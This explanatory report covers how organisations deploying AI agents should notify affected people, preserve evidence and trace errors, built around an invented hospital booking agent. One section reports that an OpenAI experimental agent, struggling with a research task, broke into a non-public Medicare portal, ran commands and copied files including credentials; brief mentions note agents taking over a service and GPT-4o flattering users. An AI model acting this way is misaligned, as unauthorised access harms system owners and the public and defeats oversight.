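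Zou and colleagues tested more persuasive notices on 1,386 people with breached passwords. Some read about the danger, some read instructions that made changing the password look easy, and some read both. Those who read both were more likely than the control group to change their passwords, but the effect was small.

Warning people when they can act immediately seems to help more. Google researchers released a browser extension that warned people as they typed a breached password, and 26% of the warnings led to a new password. People who install such an extension already care about security, so the rate would be lower among the general public. Still, a patient who only has to type one word while the message is open can respond much more easily than one who must find her login details in the evening.

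This supports the telephone calls. If a fifth of the 140 patients did not read or understand even a good text, 28 people could miss an appointment. The hospital can find them only by checking who has not replied.

### Michigan's unemployment accounts

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. MiDAS was an older kind of automated decision system that used fixed rules. It compared claims, some of them years old, with employers' records and flagged any discrepancy.

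One rule created discrepancies by itself. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other eight. The calculation is

$6,500 / 13 = $500 a week

so she appears to have earned $500 in every week for which she claimed to be out of work.

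The system then issued a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether the person had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. If she did not respond within ten days, the system recorded fraud, in many cases without staff looking at the claim. She could then owe the disputed sum, a penalty of four times that sum, and interest, so a dispute over $3,000 could become a debt of more than $15,000. She had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take money from her wages and tax refunds.

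The agency sent many questionnaires and decisions to people's online benefit accounts, which those who had found work and stopped claiming had no reason to open. Other notices went to old postal addresses. Many people therefore first learned of the accusation after the 30 days had passed, when a tax refund failed to arrive or an employer deducted money from their pay. Nobody appears to have counted these people, and the agency could hardly have done so, since it had no record of who had read its notices.

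The accusations were mostly wrong. The agency's first review covered 22,427 findings that no person had checked, and it reversed 93% of them. A fuller review covered the period from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency found fraud | Findings | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 wrongful findings. Better notices would have let people object before they lost money, and thousands of objections in the first months might have exposed the fault much sooner. But better notices would not have made the system acceptable, because staff involvement halved the error rate and still left it very high.

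In *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed claims against agency officials to go ahead because, on the facts alleged, the officials had violated a clearly established right to notice and a chance to be heard before the state took people's property. This was an early ruling, not a final judgment.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a Michigan state court case, the claimants had six months to start their case. A lower court had counted from the agency's notices, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court counted from the date the agency took the money, which meant that two of the three named plaintiffs had started in time. In 2022 it held that people could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. The state agreed that year to pay $20 million to settle.

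A hospital that posts cancellations only in its app repeats the agency's mistake on a smaller scale. The hospital can prove when it sent the message, but the patient has no reason to check the app.

### The Medicare portal

Organisations can miss notices as well. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to the company's statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had trouble locating the figures and found a way into the non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health insurance scheme, runs that website. The model ran commands, copied internal files and wrote files to the server. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found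 evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when. The table adds two later dates from other reports and gives all times in eastern Australian local time.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
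|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff first see the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin to check whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency reports to the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
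| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office knows, as do the national cyber security and AI safety bodies | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the incident public | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it, or 83 in all. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, which would mean 53 days to find the break-in and 30 to report it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and other reports give a total of 84 days because they count from the American date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email, 10 September. In American time, the email went out on 9 September.

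While OpenAI delayed, a government server remained open to attack. The flaw let an outsider run instructions on the server without an account or password, and it was still there when the agency's staff tested it in September. For at least 29 days, OpenAI had a record of a break-in through that flaw, while the agency, which could have repaired it, did not know.

### The sender's failures and the recipient's

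OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company waited 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He now thinks that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Establishing the facts was difficult because the company was searching the records of billions of test and training runs. But it could have warned the agency in a few lines that one of its models had run commands on the server, and the agency could then have started its own investigation.

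OpenAI made things worse by writing to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, even though it had much better access to the government. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not raise the subject. The same report says that OpenAI's staff used AI to help word the email and checked the result themselves. The email would have waited just as long in that inbox if staff had written it entirely by hand, although critics made much of the use of AI.

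The wording probably slowed the response too. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", the kind of message that inbox is for, and the agency's staff spent their first working day on it checking whether the vulnerability was valid. If the email had opened with "Our AI system broke into your server on 19 June", they might have treated it as a break-in from the start.

The email was also wrong, or became outdated, in saying that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, meaning passwords or keys. The company's statement later that month, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The agency needed to know this, because an agency that believes its passwords are safe has no reason to change them. Early reports will contain mistakes like this, so the sender should make any correction as prominent as the original report.

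Services Australia also made mistakes. It did not detect the break-in, and Cyprus Mail reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the incident might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security researcher Ax Sharma thinks the most important lesson of the case is how long both sides took to detect the break-in.

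The email then went unread for 35 and a half hours. Tom's Hardware reports that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, has admitted that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracts hoaxes. A check at the same hour every day would have found the message within 24 hours, so either the hour varied or somebody overlooked it. The agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It was reasonable to suspect a hoax when a stranger wrote that an AI model had hacked the server, but a phone call to OpenAI would have settled the question in an afternoon.

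Of the 92 days before the Prime Minister's office knew, 83 passed before OpenAI sent anything and nine passed inside the government. OpenAI therefore bears most of the blame for the delay. The nine days still matter because the government's delay would have been just as long if OpenAI had written on the first day.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that it "should have handled our response better". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that at the hearing Kwon promised immediate notice and regular updates, and said that the company was reviewing its tests back to November 2025. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Its handling of notification shows some sign of improvement. Infobae's *Australia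 obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that, according to Kwon, live monitoring had allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours.

The government's own review has produced recommendations but no public findings. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations and called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The text asks the government only to "consider" compulsory reporting, despite headlines announcing it, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the text creates no duty and sets no start date. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government will also clarify when its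 agencies must report and escalate incidents, and that national standards due by the end of the year are meant to prescribe a proper way to notify the government.

When the booking hospital writes to the vendor, it should also ring, ask for an acknowledgement, and ring somebody more senior if none comes within an hour or two. It should also publish a telephone number for outsiders to report that an AI system has damaged its records or entered its network, and give the person who answers the authority to wake the head of IT.

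### How much to tell people

Notices are easy to miss, but sending more of them may not help, because people stop reading messages that rarely matter. Anthropic's experiment offers evidence of this, since testers grew less careful as they received more approval requests. Patients get far fewer messages from a hospital than those testers got requests, but they also get many messages from other senders.

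Consider an invented patient with a long-term eye condition. In a year the agent takes 30 actions on her bookings. It checks her referral, reserves a room, moves her from one doctor's list to another, and so on. Four of the actions change when or where she has to go. The hospital could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | Messages a year | When she learns of a wrong cancellation | Main weakness |
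|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her of every action | 30 | The same day, if she is still reading | 26 of the 30 need nothing from her |
| Tell her of consequential actions | 4 | The same day | Somebody has to define "consequential" |
| Tell her of errors only | Usually none | When the hospital discovers it | Undiscovered errors stay hidden |
| Let her look up a history | None | When she next looks | She may never look |

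Telling people only about errors is tempting because every message would matter. But the hospital can send such a message only after it has found the error, and the patients are often the first who could find it. Suppose the hospital had texted all 140 patients at eight in the morning to say that their appointments were cancelled because the clinic was closed. If each patient had a 5% chance of ringing to query this, the chance that at least one would ring is

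1 − 0.95^140 = 99.9%

Even if only one patient in 100 would ring, the chance is 76%. The true figures are lower because the patients would not act independently and "clinic closed" is a convincing reason. Still, ordinary cancellation notices would very likely have exposed the error that morning. They are much less effective for a single wrong cancellation, where the chance that the patient rings is only 5%. For urgent appointments, staff should therefore ring the patient before or soon after the agent cancels.

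The second rule is the best default. An action is consequential if it changes when, where or whether a person receives something she was expecting, costs her money, passes her information to somebody new, or starts a deadline she has to meet. The MiDAS questionnaires were consequential because they started a deadline. The hospital should word error messages differently from routine ones, so that a patient who skims the fourth text of the year does not take "we cancelled this by mistake" for another reminder.

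Actions below the threshold can wait for a summary. In 2019 Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 smartphone users to different ways of receiving notifications for two weeks. Those who got them in three batches a day felt more attentive and less stressed than those who got them as usual, while those who got none felt more anxious. The study measured how people felt, not how well they understood the messages, but it suggests that a monthly summary would annoy patients less than 26 separate texts. However, a monthly summary would come too late for urgent news, such as a cancellation next Tuesday.

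Everything else can go in a history that patients can look up. Estonia already lets people see online who has opened their health records. For the booking agent, each entry would give the date, the change, whether a person or the agent made it, the reason in plain words, and a way to question it. A patient who saw that three appointments had been moved in two months could check whether the moves had the same cause, and a relative or patient adviser could check for her if she agreed.

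Most people will never open the history, so the hospital must not treat an entry there as notice or count any deadline from it. The history is useful when a message, a missed appointment or a suspicion gives someone a reason to look. Patients who don't use the internet should be able to get the same history by telephone, from a clerk who can see the entries and reverse a mistake during the call.

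## Preserving evidence once something has gone wrong

Staff correcting the error for the 140 patients can easily destroy the evidence of what went wrong. When a clerk restores appointment 80213, she overwrites the cancelled entry unless the database keeps a history of changes. Meanwhile, software at the hospital, the vendor and the model developer keeps deleting old records on schedule. The hospital needs a procedure for the first day that staff can follow before they know the cause.

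### The first day

Suppose the bookings manager discovers the error at nine in the morning on 10 June, about seven hours after the cancellations. She and the head of IT should work in this order:

1. **Stop further harm without wiping the system's state.** The head of IT removes the agent's permission to cancel appointments and pauses the program instead of shutting it down. A paused program keeps its working memory, which may include the notice as the agent read it and any tasks still waiting. Shutting it down clears that memory, and on a rented cloud machine may delete the temporary disk as well.
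2. **Suspend automatic deletion.** This covers scheduled deletions, mailboxes that empty themselves and backups that replace earlier backups. Some logs overwrite their oldest entries when they reach a certain size, so one busy day can erase the previous week.
3. **Copy the shortest-lived records first.** Working memory comes first, then temporary files, then any log close to its deletion date. The permission that the manager signed in March can wait until the afternoon.
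4. **Save the system as it was.** The copy should include the exact model version, the standing instructions, the settings, the tool definitions and the data that the tools returned. A clerk exports the 140 booking records before anyone restores them, which takes a few minutes and delays no patient.
5. **Record who handled each copy.** For every file, somebody writes down where it came from, who copied it and when, its hash, and where it is now. Investigators then work on a duplicate and leave the first copy alone.
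6. **Ask outside suppliers to preserve their records.** The request goes to the vendor and, through the vendor, to the model developer. If a second person is available, he should send it at nine, because a supplier may be hours away from deleting the relevant log.

In their 2002 guidelines for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Dominique Brezinski and Tom Killalea recommended copying the most short-lived evidence first and not shutting a machine down until the copying is finished. Wityak, the investigator at LevelBlue, told Help Net Security that she first wants to have the computer of the person involved secured. If the evidence exists only in that computer's memory, anything the person does next may overwrite it. A clerk who was running the agent from her own computer should therefore stop using it, even to look for the error.

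For the fourth step, Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide from a security blog, prioritizes the documents an agent retrieved and the entries in its stored memory, because they differ between runs and disappear afterwards. The model's product name is not enough to identify the version that ran, because the version behind that name may have changed by July.

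The hospital's request to suppliers should name the account and the period from 02:14 to 02:16 on 10 June. It should ask what records exist, when the supplier will delete them, and whether it has suspended the deletion. A general request such as "Please keep all relevant data" leaves the supplier to decide what is relevant. The hospital should also ask for an answer the same day, because silence could mean that nobody has read the request.

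### Repairing the system without destroying the evidence

Most of the repairs an engineer would try first alter the evidence. Restarting the agent clears any misleading earlier message from its working memory. If the vendor patches the standing instructions, nobody can test the old ones unless someone kept a copy. Retraining changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the developer can recover the old model only from a saved copy. Even questioning the agent may alter it if it stores past conversations and uses them in later tasks.

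A repair can also make the cause harder to identify. If the vendor restarts the agent and it then reads the notice correctly, the vendor's engineers cannot tell whether the restart removed the cause or the model happened to generate different words this time.

The usual solution is to copy the system before repairing it. An engineer can take a snapshot of a virtual machine, including its memory, and then repair the live system while investigators study the snapshot. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders similarly preserved the storage of the service that OpenAI's agents had taken over, and then rebuilt the service. The hospital cannot copy the model, which runs on its developer's computers, so it has to ask the developer to keep that version available. Otherwise the hospital could still read what the model did that night, but nobody could run the same model again.

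Sometimes there is no time to copy the evidence. If the agent is still cancelling cancer scans and the engineer can't pause it, he should shut it down at once, then record what he did and what evidence he probably lost.

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

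This restriction still allows evidence to be lost. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system but does not have to wait for their permission, so it could send an email at noon and make the change at one. The restriction applies to investigations, and a provider might argue that an urgent patch is corrective action, which the same paragraph requires. The paragraph also does not require the provider to save a copy of the system first. A provider can also lose evidence without altering the system, by letting its logs expire on schedule.

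Like the rest of Article 73, the rule will have little effect before December 2027 and probably would never apply to the booking agent. It binds the hospital only if the hospital cannot reach the provider. The hospital could put a stricter rule in its contract that bars the vendor from changing anything in the affected system, except to stop harm, until the vendor has saved a copy and the hospital has confirmed that the copy opens.

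### The crash data Tesla said it did not have

Asking a company to preserve its records achieves little if the company believes, or claims, that it has none. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

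When Angulo and the Benavides family sued, they wanted the detailed data that the car's Autopilot computer had recorded around the crash, but Tesla said it didn't have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs had obtained a chip from the car and hired a hacker to decode it. He found the data, along with signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along, but denied hiding it deliberately.

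The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's answer only because they had a source that Tesla did not control. A hospital that keeps its own record of each model call, with the time and request number, likewise has a source that its vendor does not control. If the vendor says it has no trace for 02:14 on 10 June, the hospital can show that a call took place and ask the vendor to look again.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jury had to judge the car and Tesla's warnings about it, not the company's record-keeping, so it is unclear from the verdict how much the missing data influenced the jurors.

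Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, Electrek (2026) reports. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed. In July Florida's attorney general, supported by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the federal appeals court to erase the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that filed a brief against the verdict, lists the appeal as pending.

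### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

Keeping the crash data would have exposed few people's private affairs, but the evidence in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI was in ChatGPT conversations with people outside the dispute. The Times sued in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs to find out how often it had reproduced their articles.

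In January 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, according to Wang (2025), the company had still not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

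OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most businesses whose software calls OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions or businesses for which OpenAI stores nothing. A few users tried to intervene, but the court denied their requests because they were not parties to the case.

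In June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order requiring OpenAI to preserve user data. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That is a reason to keep some deleted chats, but a weak reason to keep them all, since people also delete conversations about their health, marriages and employers.

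OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the newspapers named.

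The duty to keep the chats did not by itself require OpenAI to hand them over. The newspapers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted 20 million to start with. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) describes the three safeguards that satisfied Wang: cutting the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only conversations that involved the newspapers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that in January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's rejection of that offer.

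OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI followed with a less redacted version in January. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

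In July 2026 the newspapers, filing together as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI for losing evidence. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the order of 13 May, including about 5% of the conversations already selected for the sample, and had to substitute others. They also allege that it compressed tens of billions of logs so that nobody could search them, while telling the court it had no tool for searching its logs. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies violating the order or misrepresenting what it could search. The company's spokesman calls the allegations "blatantly false" in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). No ruling had emerged by November.

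American federal courts can order measures to repair the harm when a party carelessly loses electronic evidence that it should have kept and cannot replace. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can let the jury assume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party. The duty to keep evidence begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be before any court order. The Times had sent OpenAI a written reminder on 23 January 2024, 476 days before Wang's order. A hospital that relies on a letter to its vendor could lose a similar dispute about what the letter required, so its contract should include the right to suspend deletion.

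The case also shows that a narrow hold requires searchable records. If the booking vendor can find every task that involved a closure notice, it can keep those records and let the rest expire. Otherwise, the hospital must choose between keeping every patient's records and losing the evidence. The vendor should check a day later that the selected records still exist and that somebody can open them.

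### How long to keep ordinary records

Suspending deletion saves only what still exists when somebody discovers the error. OpenAI told Services Australia about the break-in to its Medicare portal 83 days after it happened. A 30-day log of that day's activity would have been gone for 53 days. In general, if an error surfaces after *D* days and staff need *S* days to find the right log and stop its deletion, the retention period *R* must satisfy

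R > D + S

OpenAI deletes the inputs and outputs of business customers' model calls from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. In 2025, Google kept the text of calls to its Gemini developer service for 55 days to detect abuse, Microsoft kept the text of Azure OpenAI calls for up to 30 days, and Amazon's Bedrock stored none by default. None of these periods would last until day 83. Suppliers also change their terms and may not let customers retrieve these logs, so the hospital or its vendor needs its own copy.

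Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both apply only to logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Six months would have covered the Medicare case with about 100 days to spare, but not the mistaken cancellation of an annual eye check, which the patient may discover only when she arrives a year later.

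Errors like that one are a reason to keep traces for a long time, and so is the time people need to realise that they have a claim. A patient in England normally has three years from learning of an injury to sue over it. If the hospital deletes its traces after six months, she has to prove her case without them, and the organisation that chose the retention period benefits from their absence. Some errors also become visible only as a pattern over several years.

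Deleting a trace protects patients in ways that access rules cannot. Once it is gone, thieves can't steal it, curious staff can't browse it, and no court can order the hospital to hand it over. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, makes the same point about minimising data in general in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. In 2025, ChatGPT's users learned that a court can override a company's promise to delete data.

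The hospital can compare these risks month by month. For the traces of one month's tasks, let *n* be the number of disputes in the coming month that will need them, *V* the value of having the trace in one dispute, *r* the chance that an outsider gets hold of the traces that month, and *L* the harm if that happens. Storage costs almost nothing, so keeping the traces for that month is worthwhile when

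n × V > r × L

Suppose *V* is €2,000, *r* is 0.1% and *L* is €500,000. The risk costs €500 a month, so the traces are worth keeping while they settle at least one dispute every four months. But the hospital shouldn't delete them as soon as disputes become rarer than that. If *n* is 0.1 from the seventh month to the eleventh, keeping the traces loses €300 a month, or €1,500 in total. If patients then arrive for annual checks that were cancelled, and *n* rises to 2 for two months, keeping the traces gains €7,000 over those months.

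These figures are invented, and a real hospital would have to guess some of its own. It should include the benefit to the patient in *V*, because a trace that proves the hospital wrong is worth a great deal to her. It should not estimate *n* only from resolved disputes, since a hospital that deletes everything after 30 days will have resolved few that arose later.

One period for all records would be either too short for the claims or too long for the private details. The booking hospital could use these:

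| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model received and produced | 15 months | Covers a check booked a year ahead, with three months to complain and investigate |
| Tool calls, approvals and database changes | 4 years | Covers the usual three years for an injury claim, with a year to spare |
| Model version, instructions, settings and tool definitions | As long as any record that refers to them | They are small and should contain no patient data |
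| Anything under a hold | Until a named person lifts the hold | A claim may outlast the ordinary period |

After 15 months the hospital could still prove what the agent did to an appointment, but might no longer be able to explain why. That is a loss to a patient who sues in the third year, and the hospital accepts it to avoid keeping every patient's text for four years. Wityak advises organisations that leave a risk in place to write down their reasons, what they are doing about it in the meantime, and when they will review it. The hospital should do this, and should make sure the vendor deletes its copies and backups on the same dates. Otherwise patients bear the risk of having their text kept longer, while investigators who rely on the hospital's schedule assume the evidence is gone.

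## Reconstructing the error

By the afternoon of 10 June, the hospital in the invented example has saved the agent's trace, the gateway's copy of the agent's calls, the history of the booking database and the signed permissions. An investigator has to work back from the 140 cancelled appointments to a cause the hospital or its vendor can change.

### From the symptom to the first wrong step

The investigator begins with a timeline. Sorting the log entries by time isn't enough, because each machine has its own clock, but he can measure the difference between two clocks from any call that both machines recorded. Suppose the gateway sent the cancellation of appointment 80213 at 02:16:05.0 and received the reply at 02:16:05.4, while the database recorded the change at 02:15:58.2. The change must have happened between the call and the reply, so the database's clock was between 6.8 and 7.2 seconds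 behind the gateway's. Unless he adds about seven seconds to the database's times, the timeline will show the cancellation before the agent's request.

Next he matches the agent's log against the database's by appointment number. A call with no matching change probably failed, and a change with no matching call was made some other way. Comparing totals is a weaker check because these mismatches can offset each other. Suppose the agent asked twice to cancel one appointment because the first reply was slow, and a clerk using the agent's account cancelled a different one. Both totals could still be 140. In this case all 140 entries match, so the agent's calls account for every cancellation.

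He then traces one appointment, 80213, backwards and checks whether each step's output was right given its input. The cancellation correctly followed the instruction to cancel everything on the list, and the list correctly followed from a search from 15 to 19 June. The search was wrong, because the model had received in full a notice that the clinic would close on Monday. The model call that wrote the search is therefore the first wrong step.

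Some wrong steps do no harm, so researchers use a stricter test. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would turn the failed run into a success. If a run has several such errors, they choose the earliest:

t* = the smallest t for which the run fails as recorded but succeeds once step t is corrected

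If the agent had searched for Monday alone, the database would have returned no appointments and the agent would have cancelled nothing. The agent could also have prevented the harm by stopping when it received a list with 140 patients on four days and none on the fifth. The search came first, so it is the decisive error.

### How well people and models find the faulty step

The booking trace has about 12 model calls, and the error is plain once somebody compares the notice with the search. Longer traces are much harder, even for specialists. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their answers and settled the doubtful cases by discussion, so the test's reference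 answers are agreed judgements.

Zhang and colleagues then had language models search the logs for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task. Its 148 traces come from agents that did web research or fixed software, and contain 841 marked errors. A model has to find all of them and give the type of each. The strictest score, which *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) also uses, counts an error only if the model gets both its location and its type right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on this score, with 11%.

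*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score for finding the faulty step on Who&When among the 2026 results considered here, at 52.7%. Its method first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each got its information and which later steps depended on it, and asks a model to choose the decisive error. With the model GLM-5.2, it also named the right agent in 72.3% of cases. Most of the gain seems to come from the method, because the same model found only 17.9% of the faulty steps when it read each log in one pass.

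A guess that is close to the error may still save an investigator time. Given the whole log at once, GLM-5.2 named a step within three of the error in 68.5% of cases, almost as often as the full method (71.7%). The investigator would then have seven steps to check, the named one and three on either side. That is a small part of a 100-step log, but it is more than half of the 12 model calls in the booking agent's trace, where it would save little time.

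The best methods also scored about 50% or lower in other recent tests. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on 126 of the Who&When failures. The best found 45.2% of the faulty steps, compared with 11.9% for a random choice.

Scores are far higher when researchers plant the errors themselves, as in the larger collection Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a program on a language model's internal signals, and *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the words and word fragments in each step.

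| Method | Faulty steps found, natural failures | Faulty steps found, planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 52.7% (Who&When) | 80.3% (300 runs from Who&When Pro) |
| Jin and colleagues | 41.6% (Who&When) | 91.4% (Who&When Pro) |
| Duan and colleagues | 27.1% (TraceElephant, 218 failures) | 90.9% (Who&When Pro) |

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, explain part of this gap. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a simple program that read each step by itself picked out 95% to 100% of the planted errors. The program could not check a step against the notice, list or instruction that made the step wrong, so it must have recognised something in the wording. In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the answers learned to use this pattern, and their scores fell by 31 to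 99 percentage points when ordinary reasoning was added to the later steps.

On a third collection, a program that saw only the words of the current step found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, an older model, found 54.5% of the natural ones. A hospital should therefore ignore a vendor's score on planted errors. It can let a model suggest two or three suspect steps, but a person has to check each one against the records.

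### The failed step and the conditions around it

All these tests are meant to identify a step, which only partly explains an error. If the report on the booking error ended with "the model searched to Friday", the vendor could do little except hope for a better model. The investigator also needs to find the conditions that made the step likely to fail or allowed the failure to cause harm.

Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that usually gives good advice because it can look up a customer's orders. When a limit on requests blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. Although the advice is the step that failed, the remedy is to raise the limit.

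For the booking error, the investigator might list these:

| Failed step or condition | How many cancellations would not have happened without it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The model searched to Friday | 140 | Vendor |
| No software compared the search dates with the notice | 140 | Vendor |
| The vendor had removed the limit of 40 cancellations | 100 | Vendor and bookings manager |
| The notice opened with "Week beginning" | Unknown until somebody tests it | Estates office |

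The numbers add up to more than 140 because most of the cancellations happened only because several things went wrong at once. So when people argue over which one was "the" cause, they are usually arguing about who should pay.

Conditions can also combine in ways that nobody foresaw. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users. Ezell and colleagues cite the company's explanation that the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. An investigator who tested those changes one at a time could have found nothing wrong with any of them.

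### Testing causes by running the task again

The model may have misread the notice because of its wording, a standing instruction to allow extra days for building work, or an earlier message, still in the model's context, about a different clinic that had closed for a week. The model might also misread a few notices of any kind by chance.

To choose between them, the investigator gives the model the exact text it received that night with one thing changed, and sees whether it still searches to Friday. He can stop each run at the search. To watch the later steps too, he has to connect the agent to a copy of the booking database as it stood at 02:14, because a rerun on the live system could cancel real appointments. A recording of the database's replies would not be enough, since it contains no reply to a search for Monday alone.

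One rerun proves very little. Suppose he runs each version 50 times and gets these invented results:

| Text given to the model | Runs that searched to Friday |
|---|---|
| As on the night | 18 of 50 |
| Notice reworded: "Eye clinic closed on Monday 15 June only" | 1 of 50 |
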